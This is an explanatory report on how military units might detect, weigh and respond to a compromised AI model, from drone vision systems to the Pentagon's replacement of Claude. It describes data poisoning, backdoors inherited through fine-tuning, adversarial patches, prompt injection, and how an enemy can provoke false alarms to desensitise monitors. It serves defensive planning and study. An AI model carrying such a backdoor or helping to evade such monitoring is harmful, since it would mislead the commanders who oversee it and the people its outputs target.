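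During another test in July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat, from a rival manufacturer, hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reported in August, citing one anonymous source, that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause. A Pentagon technology office paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software and said it stood behind its product. None of these accounts describes an attack. But the July collision happened while officials were working on one boat and another was still moving, which shows why a unit that suspects an attack should stop or separate the systems that could be affected before it starts to investigate.

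In late February 2026 a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the US campaign there. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to nearly 200. Critics quickly blamed AI, which the US military was using to help select targets. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts instead. These sources said the analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the target database.

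The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also points to faulty historical data, but says AI tools almost certainly helped with other parts of the strike. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target and were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times covered their inquiries.

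If these accounts are right, a new model using the same database would have made the same mistake. Engineers who examined such a model could find its weights intact and its test scores normal. The remedy would be to correct the record and connect the databases.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the third case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to act against a Chinese ship after an intelligence report said that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds, from CNN's account, that an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with secret intercepts and open sources and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format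 the finding as a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and halted the operation. The story relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The sources also told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

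CNN's sources blamed the chatbot for the error, which the analyst evidently didn't catch. But an enemy could try to cause the same error by planting false shipping records where such a system would find them. Similarly, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says that decision-support systems in general become more useful but also more exposed as they draw on more commercial and public data. Investigators would therefore need to trace a false finding like this one to the documents behind it before ruling out an attack.

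### How likely an attack is after an alarm

Suppose attacks on the drone unit's model begin on one day in 500. The unit's alarm sounds when the day's disagreements reach 17. This happens on 79% of days under an attack that doubles the error rate and on 2.4% of other days. Over 10,000 days, the unit would get about 16 alarms on the 20 days when an attack begins and about 240 on the other 9,980. Only 16 of the 256 alarms, or about 6%, would result from an attack.

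It is easier to see the effect of a second alarm by using odds, which are the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. They start at 1 to 499. An alarm is about 33 times as likely under attack as otherwise (0.79 ÷ 0.024), so each one multiplies the odds by 33:

Odds of an attack after *n* alarms in a row = (1 ÷ 499) × 33^*n*

After one alarm the odds are about 0.066, or a 6% chance. After two they are about 2.18, or a 69% chance. Both figures would be slightly higher if the unit allowed for attacks that began earlier and didn't set off the alarm on the first day.

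The rise from 6% to 69% holds only if the two alarms are independent and only an attack makes alarms more common. Weather breaks both conditions, because snow can set off an alarm by confusing the model on Monday and will probably still be there on Tuesday. If snow, a new camera or some other ordinary change arrived on one day in 50 and also doubled the error rate, the probabilities would be very different.

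| Explanation | Before any alarm | After one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.2% | 4% | 9% |
| Snow or another ordinary change | 2% | 39% | 87% |
| Nothing has changed | 97.8% | 57% | 4% |

Two alarms are strong evidence that something has changed, but snow explains them as well as an attack does and is ten times as common. Even a week of alarms couldn't raise the chance of an attack above one in 11. The unit would do better to spend the second day on the checks in the earlier table. If those checks rule out snow and every other ordinary change, the probability of an attack goes back up to about 69%.

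The starting figure matters just as much. If the unit has learned of a break-in at its contractor and already puts the chance of a compromised model at 20%, one alarm raises it to about 89%, as long as nothing else explains the alarm. Since nobody knows the true rate of attacks, the unit should repeat the calculation with several starting figures and see whether its decision changes.

### The choices

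The least disruptive choice is to keep using the system and monitor it more closely. Brennen lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among the topics that an incident policy should address, meaning whether staff should observe a possible attacker or stop them at once. Observing the attacker may reveal which vehicles the enemy wants to hide, but crews may act on wrong labels in the meantime.

The unit can instead require an analyst to confirm each label before anyone acts on it. Analysts who can check 200 images a day can't confirm 10,000, so the unit would have to apply the rule only to labels that could lead to a strike. In a large campaign, even those can be too many to check. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to the Washington Post. At ten minutes each, confirming 1,000 targets would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts.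 The analysts also need information that didn't come from the suspect system. Albergotti notes that, in the case of Minab, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

Limiting the model to low-risk tasks keeps some of its benefit. The drone unit could stop using the labels to choose targets but still use them to decide which video the analysts watch first. Even that use is riskier than it seems, because an analyst with eight hours of video and two hours to watch it may never reach the part the model ranked last.

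Isolation means disconnecting the system so that it can't receive updates or pass its outputs to anyone else. The crews could still see the labels on their own screens, but a false "ambulance" label would no longer appear on the shared map. Other units would lose the correct labels too. Isolation makes most sense when the staff suspect an intruder in the update server or when other systems act on the model's output automatically.

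Withdrawal means the unit stops using the model and switches to its fallback. This is simple if the model only draws boxes on a video, but much harder if other software depends on it. RUSI describes the Pentagon's effort to remove Anthropic's language model, Claude, as disentangling assets, staff and knowledge rather than unplugging a product.

### When to withdraw a model

To compare the choices, the commander has to estimate two losses over the same period, such as a day, relative to using a sound model. *W* is the loss from withdrawing the model and relying on a slower or less accurate fallback. *C* is the loss from using a compromised model, counting only the loss that withdrawing it would avoid. The probability that the model is compromised is *p*.

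If the unit withdraws the model, it loses *W* whether or not the suspicion was right. If it keeps using the model, it loses *C* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is *p* × *C*. Withdrawal is the better choice when:

*p* × *C* > *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* ÷ *C*

If the unit would lose one point a day by withdrawing the model and 20 by using a compromised one, the threshold for withdrawal is a probability of compromise of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. One alarm, which puts that probability at 6%, would just justify withdrawal. If the two losses were equal, the unit would have to be certain the model was compromised before withdrawing it. *C* excludes damage that would happen even if the model were withdrawn. For example, if a painted panel fools the analysts as well as the model, withdrawing the model wouldn't prevent the mistake.

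The points are the weakest part of the method, because somebody has to decide how many missed tanks are as bad as one strike on an ambulance. Commanders already make such judgements without writing them down. A written estimate at least lets others see which assumption a decision depends on. The estimate doesn't have to be precise if the probability is far from the threshold.

Combat changes both losses, and it can move the threshold in either direction.

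| Situation | Loss from withdrawal (*W*) | Loss from using a compromised model (*C*) | Withdraw above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sector, where analysts can label most of the video | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Enemy assault, when analysts can't keep up | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| Planned strikes on a road that ambulances use | 2 | 100 | 2% |

During the assault, a compromised model does more harm than on a quiet day, but losing the model does even more harm, so the threshold for withdrawing it rises tenfold. On the ambulance road, the threshold falls to 2% because a wrong label could kill patients and the unit can postpone the strikes. A fixed rule such as "withdraw after two alarms" would therefore be too cautious during the assault and reckless on the ambulance road.

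The rule compares only two choices, but a partial restriction is often better than either. Suppose that during the assault, confirming every strike label adds three points of loss from delay and prevents two-thirds of the damage from a compromised model. The expected loss is then 3 + 10*p*.

| Choice during the assault | Expected loss at 6% | Expected loss at 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.8 | 20.7 |
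| Require confirmation | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Withdraw | 15 | 15 |

In this example, the unit should keep using the system without restriction if the probability that the model is compromised is below 15%, and require confirmation if it is higher. Withdrawing the system is never the best choice, even if the unit is certain that the model is compromised, because analysts do better when they check the important labels than when they have to label everything.

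### False alarms that the enemy provokes

An enemy might be able to make the unit withdraw a sound model just by putting patterned panels on scrap lorries, if the model misidentified them and the analysts did not. Panels that appeared in 400 of the day's 10,000 images would add about eight disagreements to the analysts' sample of 200, enough to trigger an alarm more often than not. If the unit always withdrew the model after an alarm, the enemy could cheaply force it out of use on the morning of an assault.

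The withdrawal rule gives some protection, since it raises the threshold when the model is most valuable. But the enemy could provoke the alarm the evening before an assault, while the sector is quiet and the threshold is 5%. The commander's estimate of *W* should therefore include the chance of an assault before the model is back in service. If the unit needs two days to restore the model and expects an assault within the week, the loss from withdrawal is much larger than an estimate based only on the quiet evening.

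Repeated provocation can also hide a real attack. If the enemy raises the share of ordinary days with an alarm from 2.4% to 20%, an alarm multiplies the odds that the model is compromised by about 4 instead of 33. One alarm would then raise the probability from 0.2% to only 0.8%, and two in a row to about 3%. Crews would reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and the enemy could then use a backdoor without anyone responding.

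The unit can make it harder for the enemy to provoke a withdrawal by sampling vehicles instead of frames and by removing known panels from the count. It can also require other evidence before withdrawing the model, such as a failed hash check or a fault in the stored test cases, which the enemy can't cause by painting lorries. The staff should keep the withdrawal threshold secret and avoid obvious reactions to an alarm. If the drones stop flying within an hour every time the enemy puts out panels, the enemy will learn that the panels work.

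### Who may switch a system off

Crews may have to keep using a model they know is wrong if only a distant headquarters can stop the system, but if anyone can stop it for everyone, one frightened operator or one intruder can disable every drone. A sensible arrangement is to require more authority for larger steps. Any operator should be able to disregard a label or stop an engagement without asking. The officer on shift could require confirmation or isolate a drone, and the unit's commander could withdraw the model. Whoever manages a model shared by several units should decide whether to withdraw it everywhere.

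Technical staff should estimate the probability of compromise, but the commander is better placed to judge the losses from keeping or suspending the system. Both need deputies, because an alarm may come when they are off duty. A drone that loses its radio link can't receive instructions, so the unit has to decide before take-off whether a failed check will make it return, stop labelling, or continue with a warning. Some contractors may also want to be able to turn the system off remotely. That could help after a bad update, but an intruder at the contractor could also turn it off.

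US policy requires the means to stop a weapon but leaves commanders much of the decision about when to stop it. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator.

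The directive doesn't set a level of suspicion at which a commander must withdraw a model. It also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a language model that summarises captured files. The drone unit's model falls outside the directive when it runs on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, but it could fall inside as part of an armed drone that identifies targets.

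The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is broader but not legally binding. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under it, states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and not trust them too readily. A state could do all of this and still leave its units unsure who decides whether to keep using a system. Brennen therefore recommends that an organisation's own policy name, among other things, the people who decide and those who are accountable.

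### Overtrust and lost skill

Human confirmation works only if the people confirming are willing to disagree with the model. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". They weren't studying analysts in combat, where mistakes matter more but there is less time to check.

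Some of CNN's sources described a similar problem in intelligence work, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the Chinese ship story. They said younger analysts in particular were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. Some veteran officials added that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share intelligence faster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, gave Albergotti a related warning that relying too much on machines could cut human review short.

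Overtrust can change which choice is best. In the assault example, confirmation was the best choice at 69% because analysts prevented two-thirds of the damage. If they usually accept the model's label and prevent only a sixth, the expected loss from confirmation rises from 9.9 to about 20.3 points, and withdrawal becomes the better choice, with an expected loss of 15 points. The unit can measure overtrust by adding deliberately wrong labels to a training exercise and counting how many the analysts correct. It can also have analysts write down their own answer before they see the model's.

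Lost manual skill has the opposite effect, because it makes withdrawal more harmful. If analysts have relied on the model for a year and now label video slowly, the unit might lose 25 points by withdrawing it during the assault, instead of 15. With overtrust as well, the unit would have no good choice left, since it would lose about 21 points by continuing, 20 by confirming and 25 by withdrawing.

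Some evidence suggests that such skills can fade quickly. In a four-week experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 67 people used AI to help them judge whether news headlines and images were real. By the end, their ability to judge unaided had fallen by 15.3%, according to Afisha Daily's *Частое общение с ИИ снижает критическое мышление*, a Russian summary of a Guardian article. This was a small study of a different task, so the drone unit shouldn't assume the same rate of decline. It could instead have analysts label an hour of video by hand each week and record their speed and errors, which would also give the commander a much better estimate of *W*.

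### Acting on suspicion or waiting for proof

The best argument for acting on suspicion is that proof may arrive too late or not at all. In the quiet sector, withdrawing the model loses one point a day, while using a compromised one loses 20 points a day. If the model has a 10% chance of being compromised, continuing to use it for three weeks while specialists investigate has an expected loss of 42 points, compared with 21 for withdrawing it. Some harm also can't be reversed. Officials who delayed boarding the Chinese ship to check the report risked letting real weapons parts through, but they could still track the ship. Boarding it immediately would have risked a firefight with the crew, which they couldn't have undone.

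The argument for waiting depends on how many alarms are false. With the rule of 17, the drone unit would get about nine false alarms a year even if nobody attacked it. If it withdrew the model each time and took three days to restore it, it would be without the model's labels for 26 days a year. During each withdrawal, crews would also have to use a fallback, which has errors of its own. Withdrawing the model early can even help a real attacker, who learns that the unit has noticed something and can change methods before anyone finds out how the attack worked.

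Both arguments are weaker when the step is small and easy to reverse. Requiring confirmation for an hour does little harm, and it gives the staff time to compare the hashes, run the stored test cases, find out whether anything changed overnight, and then decide again with a better estimate. A few percent chance that the model is compromised is enough to justify a step like that, while withdrawing the model in the middle of an assault should require much stronger evidence. Every restriction also needs a scheduled review, or an hour's precaution can become permanent without anyone noticing.

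Sometimes the checks can't establish whether a model is compromised. After the break-in at the contractor, the unit might find matching hashes, normal error rates and a clean scan, but there might still be a 20% chance that the model contains a backdoor of a kind the scanner can't find. Waiting is unlikely to change that figure until the enemy uses the trigger. In the quiet sector, 20% is well above the threshold for withdrawal, so the unit should withdraw the model. During the assault, 20% is below the threshold for withdrawal but above the 15% at which confirmation is worth the delay. The commander should keep using the model, have analysts confirm every strike label, and replace the model as soon as the fighting allows.

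## Replacing a compromised model

When a commander withdraws the drone unit's model, how soon crews can use a substitute depends mostly on what the unit prepared before the alarm.

### The immediate options

The table compares the options for the drone unit, with rough estimates of the times.

| Option | Time to switch | What the unit loses | Cost of keeping it ready | Attacks it shares with the original |
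|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes if the file is on the drone, hours if technicians have to load it | Accuracy on newer vehicles, seasons and cameras | Low: storage and regular tests | Most evasion attacks, and any poisoning or backdoor older than the stored version |
| Second model on the drone | Seconds | Perhaps a few points of accuracy | High: a second round of data, training and testing | Depends on how much data and software the two models share |
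| Another supplier's model | Days with a contract and tests in place, otherwise months | Unknown until someone tests it | Moderate: a contract, regular tests and software that accepts either model | Probably few, unless both suppliers built on the same public model |
| Rule-based software | Seconds | The names of the vehicles | Low | No poisoning or backdoors, but decoys fool it |
| People | Minutes for the most urgent images, days to bring in more analysts | Most of the speed | Regular practice | Good camouflage and decoys |

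Rollback is often the easiest choice, because the old version already works with the drone's computer and the software around it. The unit should pick the newest known-good version that predates the earliest plausible date of the attack. Analysts can estimate the loss of accuracy by running that version on images they checked last week. If it gets 9% wrong and the current model gets 5% wrong, crews will see about four more wrong labels in every hundred. The old version may also miss every example of a vehicle that reached the front in July, a more serious problem that the average can hide.

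A second model on the drone gives the fastest switch with the smallest loss, but the unit has to keep retraining it as conditions change. Otherwise, the second model will have the same gaps as an old version of the first. Another supplier's model is more likely to make different mistakes, but its output may come in a different format, and its users will need time to learn where it fails.

Rule-based software follows instructions that a person wrote, so it has no training data for the enemy to poison. It could mark anything in the drone's thermal video that is warmer than the ground and moving faster than a person can run. It couldn't distinguish a tank from a bus, and it would miss a parked tank with a cold engine, but it would show the analysts which parts of the video to watch first.

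People are the most flexible fallback but the slowest. The unit's analysts can check 200 of the 10,000 images a day, or 2%. The gap can be far larger in planning work. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main intelligence and targeting platform. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Assuming ten eight-hour workdays, that cuts the work from 4,000 person-hours to four. Sankar sells the software, so he may be exaggerating, but even if the true saving were a tenth of that, a headquarters that lost the system couldn't keep up the same pace by hand.

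The unit can respond in stages. In the first minute, crews stop acting on labels that nobody has confirmed. Within the hour, the drones switch to the second model, and over the following weeks the contractor prepares a clean replacement.

A good fallback also changes when the unit should withdraw the original. In the earlier example of an enemy assault, withdrawing the model cost 15 points a day and a compromised model cost 30, so the threshold for withdrawal was 50%. If a second model reduces the loss from withdrawal to 3 points, that threshold falls to 10%. This assumes that the second model is sound. Let *s* be the chance that an attack which compromised the original also compromised the second model. Switching is then better than carrying on when:

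*p* > *W* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *C*)

*p* and *C* mean the same as in the earlier withdrawal rule, and *W* is the loss from switching. If *s* is 50%, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. If *s* is 90%, the threshold reaches 100%, so the second model is useless as a response to an attack. In the same example, switching to a second model with *s* at 50% has an expected loss of 3 + 15*p*, compared with 3 + 10*p* for keeping the original and having analysts confirm the important labels, so the unit would do better to keep the original.

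### Why two models can fail together

If the original model learned from poisoned March footage that covered launchers are lorries, a second model trained on the same footage learned the same error, even if its design is different. Two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can also inherit its backdoor, because fine-tuning often leaves most of the early layers nearly unchanged. The models may also share ordinary software, such as the program that resizes images, the list that turns numbers into labels, or the server that sends out updates.

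Running extra copies of a system protects against accidents but does little against an attacker. Copies of the same flight software on separate computers all have the same vulnerabilities, as Salehi and Pattabiraman point out in *Chameleon* (2026). Another computer can take over if one burns out, but an intruder who can break into one can break into the rest.

The component records should show what the two models have in common. A supplier may not want to reveal that its product is a fine-tuned public model, so the contract should require the supplier to disclose this.

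The unit can then run both models on its private test set. Suppose the original gets 5% of 2,000 images wrong and the second model gets 8% wrong, which is 100 and 160 images. If their errors were unrelated, the number of images that both got wrong would be about:

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 8

This figure could vary between about 3 and 13 by chance alone. If the models share 70 errors, the second model corrects only 30 of the original's 100 mistakes. Some overlap is normal because blurred images are hard for any model. The testers should therefore repeat the count using only clear images and check whether the two models give the same wrong label.

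Ordinary images don't show how the models would behave under attack. To test this, specialists can design patches against the original model, photograph them on real vehicles, and run the pictures through both models. If the patches fool the original on 80 vehicles out of 100 and the second model on 70, switching would give little protection. To test for shared backdoors, the contractor can plant a harmless one in a copy of the shared pretrained model, fine-tune both models from that copy, and check whether the trigger works in each. The backdoor test takes two extra training runs, so the contractor should do it before there is an emergency.

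An intelligence cell can test a replacement language model by giving it the prompt injections that worked on the compromised one. A smaller, cheaper fallback needs especially careful testing, because NIST found that attacks on robust models often work on weaker ones.

### Automatic switching

Some failures leave no time for a person to choose a fallback. If a neural network is flying an aircraft towards a hillside, the switch has to happen within a second or two. Engineers use an arrangement called run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor can take control away from the network:

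1. The network proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor, a separate program, reads the aircraft's speed, height and position and calculates whether the command would bring it too close to a limit.
3. If the command is safe, the monitor passes it to the aircraft's controls.
4. If it isn't, the monitor ignores the network and hands control to a backup controller that knows only a few manoeuvres, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
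5. The backup keeps control until the aircraft is well inside its limits. In a cautious design, a person must also agree before the network gets control back.

The backup flies less well than the network, but it is simple enough that engineers can verify, through mathematics and testing, that it stays within the limits. They don't have to verify the network, because the monitor blocks its dangerous commands.

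The monitor has to act while the backup still has room to recover. For a drone flying towards a wall, the distance it needs is:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the time the switch takes and *a* is how hard the backup can brake. At 20 metres a second, with a half-second switch and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. At 30 metres a second it needs about 128. The monitor will switch too late if it allows too little room, and will keep interrupting a network that is working properly if it allows too much.

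The US military has tested such a safeguard in flight on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022, AI agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew the jet against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board ready to take over. The team had no major problems but found some differences between the flights and its simulations, according to DARPA (2023).

During such flights, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged in 2022, when they upgraded the jet to run machine-learning models. Keeping the monitor separate from the AI agent also helps against attackers, because someone who corrupts the agent doesn't automatically gain control of the monitor.

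Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the X-62A's dogfights. That is a good safety record, but it means the dogfights didn't show how well a pilot could recover from a dangerous command. The jet has since made 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop.

A test plan for the same jet went further in checking the switch. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned flight in which a neural network would control one aircraft near another. One monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area, the safety trips would act as a second switch, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. For some runs, the testers planned to replace the network with a scripted controller that could steer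 towards a limit on purpose, so they would not have to wait for the network to make a mistake.

None of these tests involved an attack, and the method works best when engineers can write the limits as numbers. The drone unit's model breaks no flight limit when it labels a tank an ambulance. A monitor for labels would have to rely on weaker signals, such as a failed hash check or a mismatch with a thermal camera's reading. There is also no simple, verified program that could take over recognising tanks. The drone could instead switch to a cautious behaviour, such as drawing boxes around vehicles without labelling them and blocking any automatic engagement.

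### Learned stand-ins for compromised flight software

The Chameleon experiments tested a way to replace part of a vehicle's software during a mission without stopping the vehicle. The attack corrupted the software's memory, not a trained model. Salehi and Pattabiraman used a buffer overflow, in which the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can let the attacker take control of the program. Many defences respond by stopping the program, which could crash a drone in flight.

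Chameleon divides the vehicle's control software into 12 to 26 parts, depending on the vehicle, and prepares a small neural network as a stand-in for each. To train the stand-ins, the researchers ran more than 100 missions per vehicle and recorded each part's inputs and outputs ten times a second. Each stand-in learned to predict one part's next output from that part's recent inputs and the vehicle's speed, position and other readings. When a detector finds an attack, Chameleon disables the affected part and sends its inputs to the stand-in.

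The stand-in does nearly the same job as the original program, but it takes a fixed number of values and does arithmetic with them. An attacker therefore has no obvious way to exploit it with a message that is too long for the original.

Salehi and Pattabiraman ran five simulated missions, five times each, with an attacker who tried to divert the vehicle. They counted a mission as recovered if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination, a margin they based on the accuracy of ordinary GPS receivers.

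| Response to the attack | Average distance from destination | Range across missions | Missions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's stand-in | 7.8 m | 5.1–9.6 m | 5 of 5 |
| Default values (Gecko) | 48.2 m | 29.2–69.3 m | 0 of 5 |
| None | 271 m | 26.9–380.3 m | 0 of 5 |

Gecko, an earlier system, replaces the affected part with a simpler version. In these tests, the simpler version returned fixed values recorded at the start of the mission, and the vehicle sometimes climbed unexpectedly or froze in place. The comparison may be unfair to Gecko, because engineers can also write a better substitute by hand, and the experiment didn't include one. Salehi and Pattabiraman also had to complete parts of the published Gecko software themselves.

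False alarms did little harm. In ten simulated missions with no attack, vehicles that switched to a stand-in ended 5.4 metres from their destinations on average, and 8.9 metres at worst. A vehicle with a fallback this good can switch to it on weak evidence of an attack. Chameleon used only about 8.5% more processor time on the three real vehicles (two drones and a ground rover), and all the stand-ins for one vehicle took up at most 5.5 megabytes.

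The attacked missions were simulated for safety, so nobody knows how well a real drone would recover in wind or under jamming. One mission came within half a metre of counting as a failure. The method depends on the detector recognising the attack, because otherwise the compromised part keeps running. It also depends on nobody having tampered with the stand-ins or their training data.

Chameleon wouldn't repair the drone unit's vision model. It works because many control tasks are regular enough for a small network to learn, and because the researchers could record the software before anyone attacked it. A substitute trained to copy a poisoned vision model would also learn to label covered launchers as lorries. The unit could still keep a differently built substitute on the drone for each important part, as Chameleon does, but the vision substitute would need its own checked training data.

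### Getting the replacement to the drones

Suppose the unit has a clean model in a 50-megabyte file and 40 drones to load it onto. A radio link that carries 100 kilobits a second would take about 67 minutes to send the file to one drone, and the enemy could jam the link or locate the transmitter in that time. If loading the file by cable takes a technician ten minutes per drone, two technicians could finish all 40 in three hours and 20 minutes. But they would have to wait for any drones that are out with patrols, which may not return for days.

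Language models are much larger. One with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it to a headquarters over a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link would take about 31 hours, so delivering it on a disk may be quicker.

The unit can avoid most of this by storing the second model on each drone in advance. To switch models, it then only has to send a short signed command, which gets through even on a poor link. However, the enemy could recover both models from a crashed drone. The unit can reduce that risk by encrypting the second model and including the key in the command, so that a drone lost before the switch doesn't reveal the second model.

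Classified networks also delay replacement. Many have no internet connection, so staff have to bring the replacement model in on physical media, scan it, and get approval to run it. Approval for one network may not count on another. The unit should get these approvals for its fallback model while the original still works, because an approval that normally takes three weeks may take just as long during a battle.

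During the replacement, some drones will have the new model while others still have the old one, and the shared map will contain labels from both. The unit already logs the hash of the model behind each label. It should also send that hash to the map so that other units can ignore labels from the compromised version. A commander may choose to update five of 40 drones first and watch them for a day. This limits the damage if the replacement is faulty, but leaves the other 35 with the compromised model for another day. That delay is hard to justify unless analysts are confirming the labels in the meantime.

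The enemy may have got in through the update channel. After a break-in at the contractor's server, the unit shouldn't download the replacement from that server until investigators have cleared it. It can ask for the file on a disk and have someone at the contractor read out the hash over a separate line. The drones can also require two signatures, one from the contractor and one from a military test team, so that an intruder would have to steal two private keys. Both signers need deputies, or one person's leave could delay an urgent repair.

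Signatures don't stop an attacker from sending an old file, because every version the contractor has signed still has a valid signature, including the compromised one. To prevent this, each update can carry a number, and the drone can reject any update whose number isn't higher than the last. The rule would also block a legitimate rollback, so the contractor has to put the old weights in a new package, give it the next number, and sign it again. The unit should practise this so that it doesn't first discover the problem when 40 drones reject the known-good version.

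### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The best public evidence on how long it takes to replace a large military model comes from a contract dispute rather than an attack on a model. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes", and the talks broke down. On 27 February 2026, a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline to stop using the company's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

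A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors the same time to stop using them on Pentagon work. The affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions only for critical operations with no viable alternative, and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

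No second model was ready, because Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called this reliance on one model a mistake, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He had warned early on that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

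Some tasks depended on Claude more than others. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing bomb damage are older than any large language model, and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helped people use them. An add-on can still be hard to remove. Sources in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software because Maven contained prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other staff expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

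An official said that by mid-March staff were manually doing some data searches in Excel that Claude had done before. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff put off the change because they preferred Claude, and one federal agency's technology chief planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement.

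The replacement took less time than Saunders expected but longer than Hegseth allowed. On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth set the deadline and 39 days after the deadline passed. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. This casts doubt on whether Maven had fully switched months earlier, though the remaining use may have been in other systems. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at CSET, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

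According to Sankar, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose weights are public, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said the change had no operational impact, but his company had to do much of the work, which gives him an interest in saying this. The staff who went back to Excel would probably disagree. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. These are opinions, and neither side has published test results that would show how much performance the military lost or gained.

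An emergency replacement could be harder, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. If staff had suspected a backdoor, they would have had to stop using the model or check its outputs from the first day, with no other model approved for the classified systems. But a real attack would also have given them a stronger reason to hurry, and fewer of them would have held out for a settlement. Seven months is therefore a poor forecast for the next case, but it gives some idea of how long a force with one deeply embedded model and no approved substitute may need its fallback.

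The Pentagon now has several suppliers, which should make the next replacement faster, but it also has many more users to move. Michael said at a 2026 conference that the number of government employees using AI each month had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, Military Times reports.

The courts have split over the order. A California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the government's wider restrictions, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's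 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This part of the court's reasoning would apply to any supplier, including the companies that replaced Anthropic, which also train their own models and create the same risk if they send updates.

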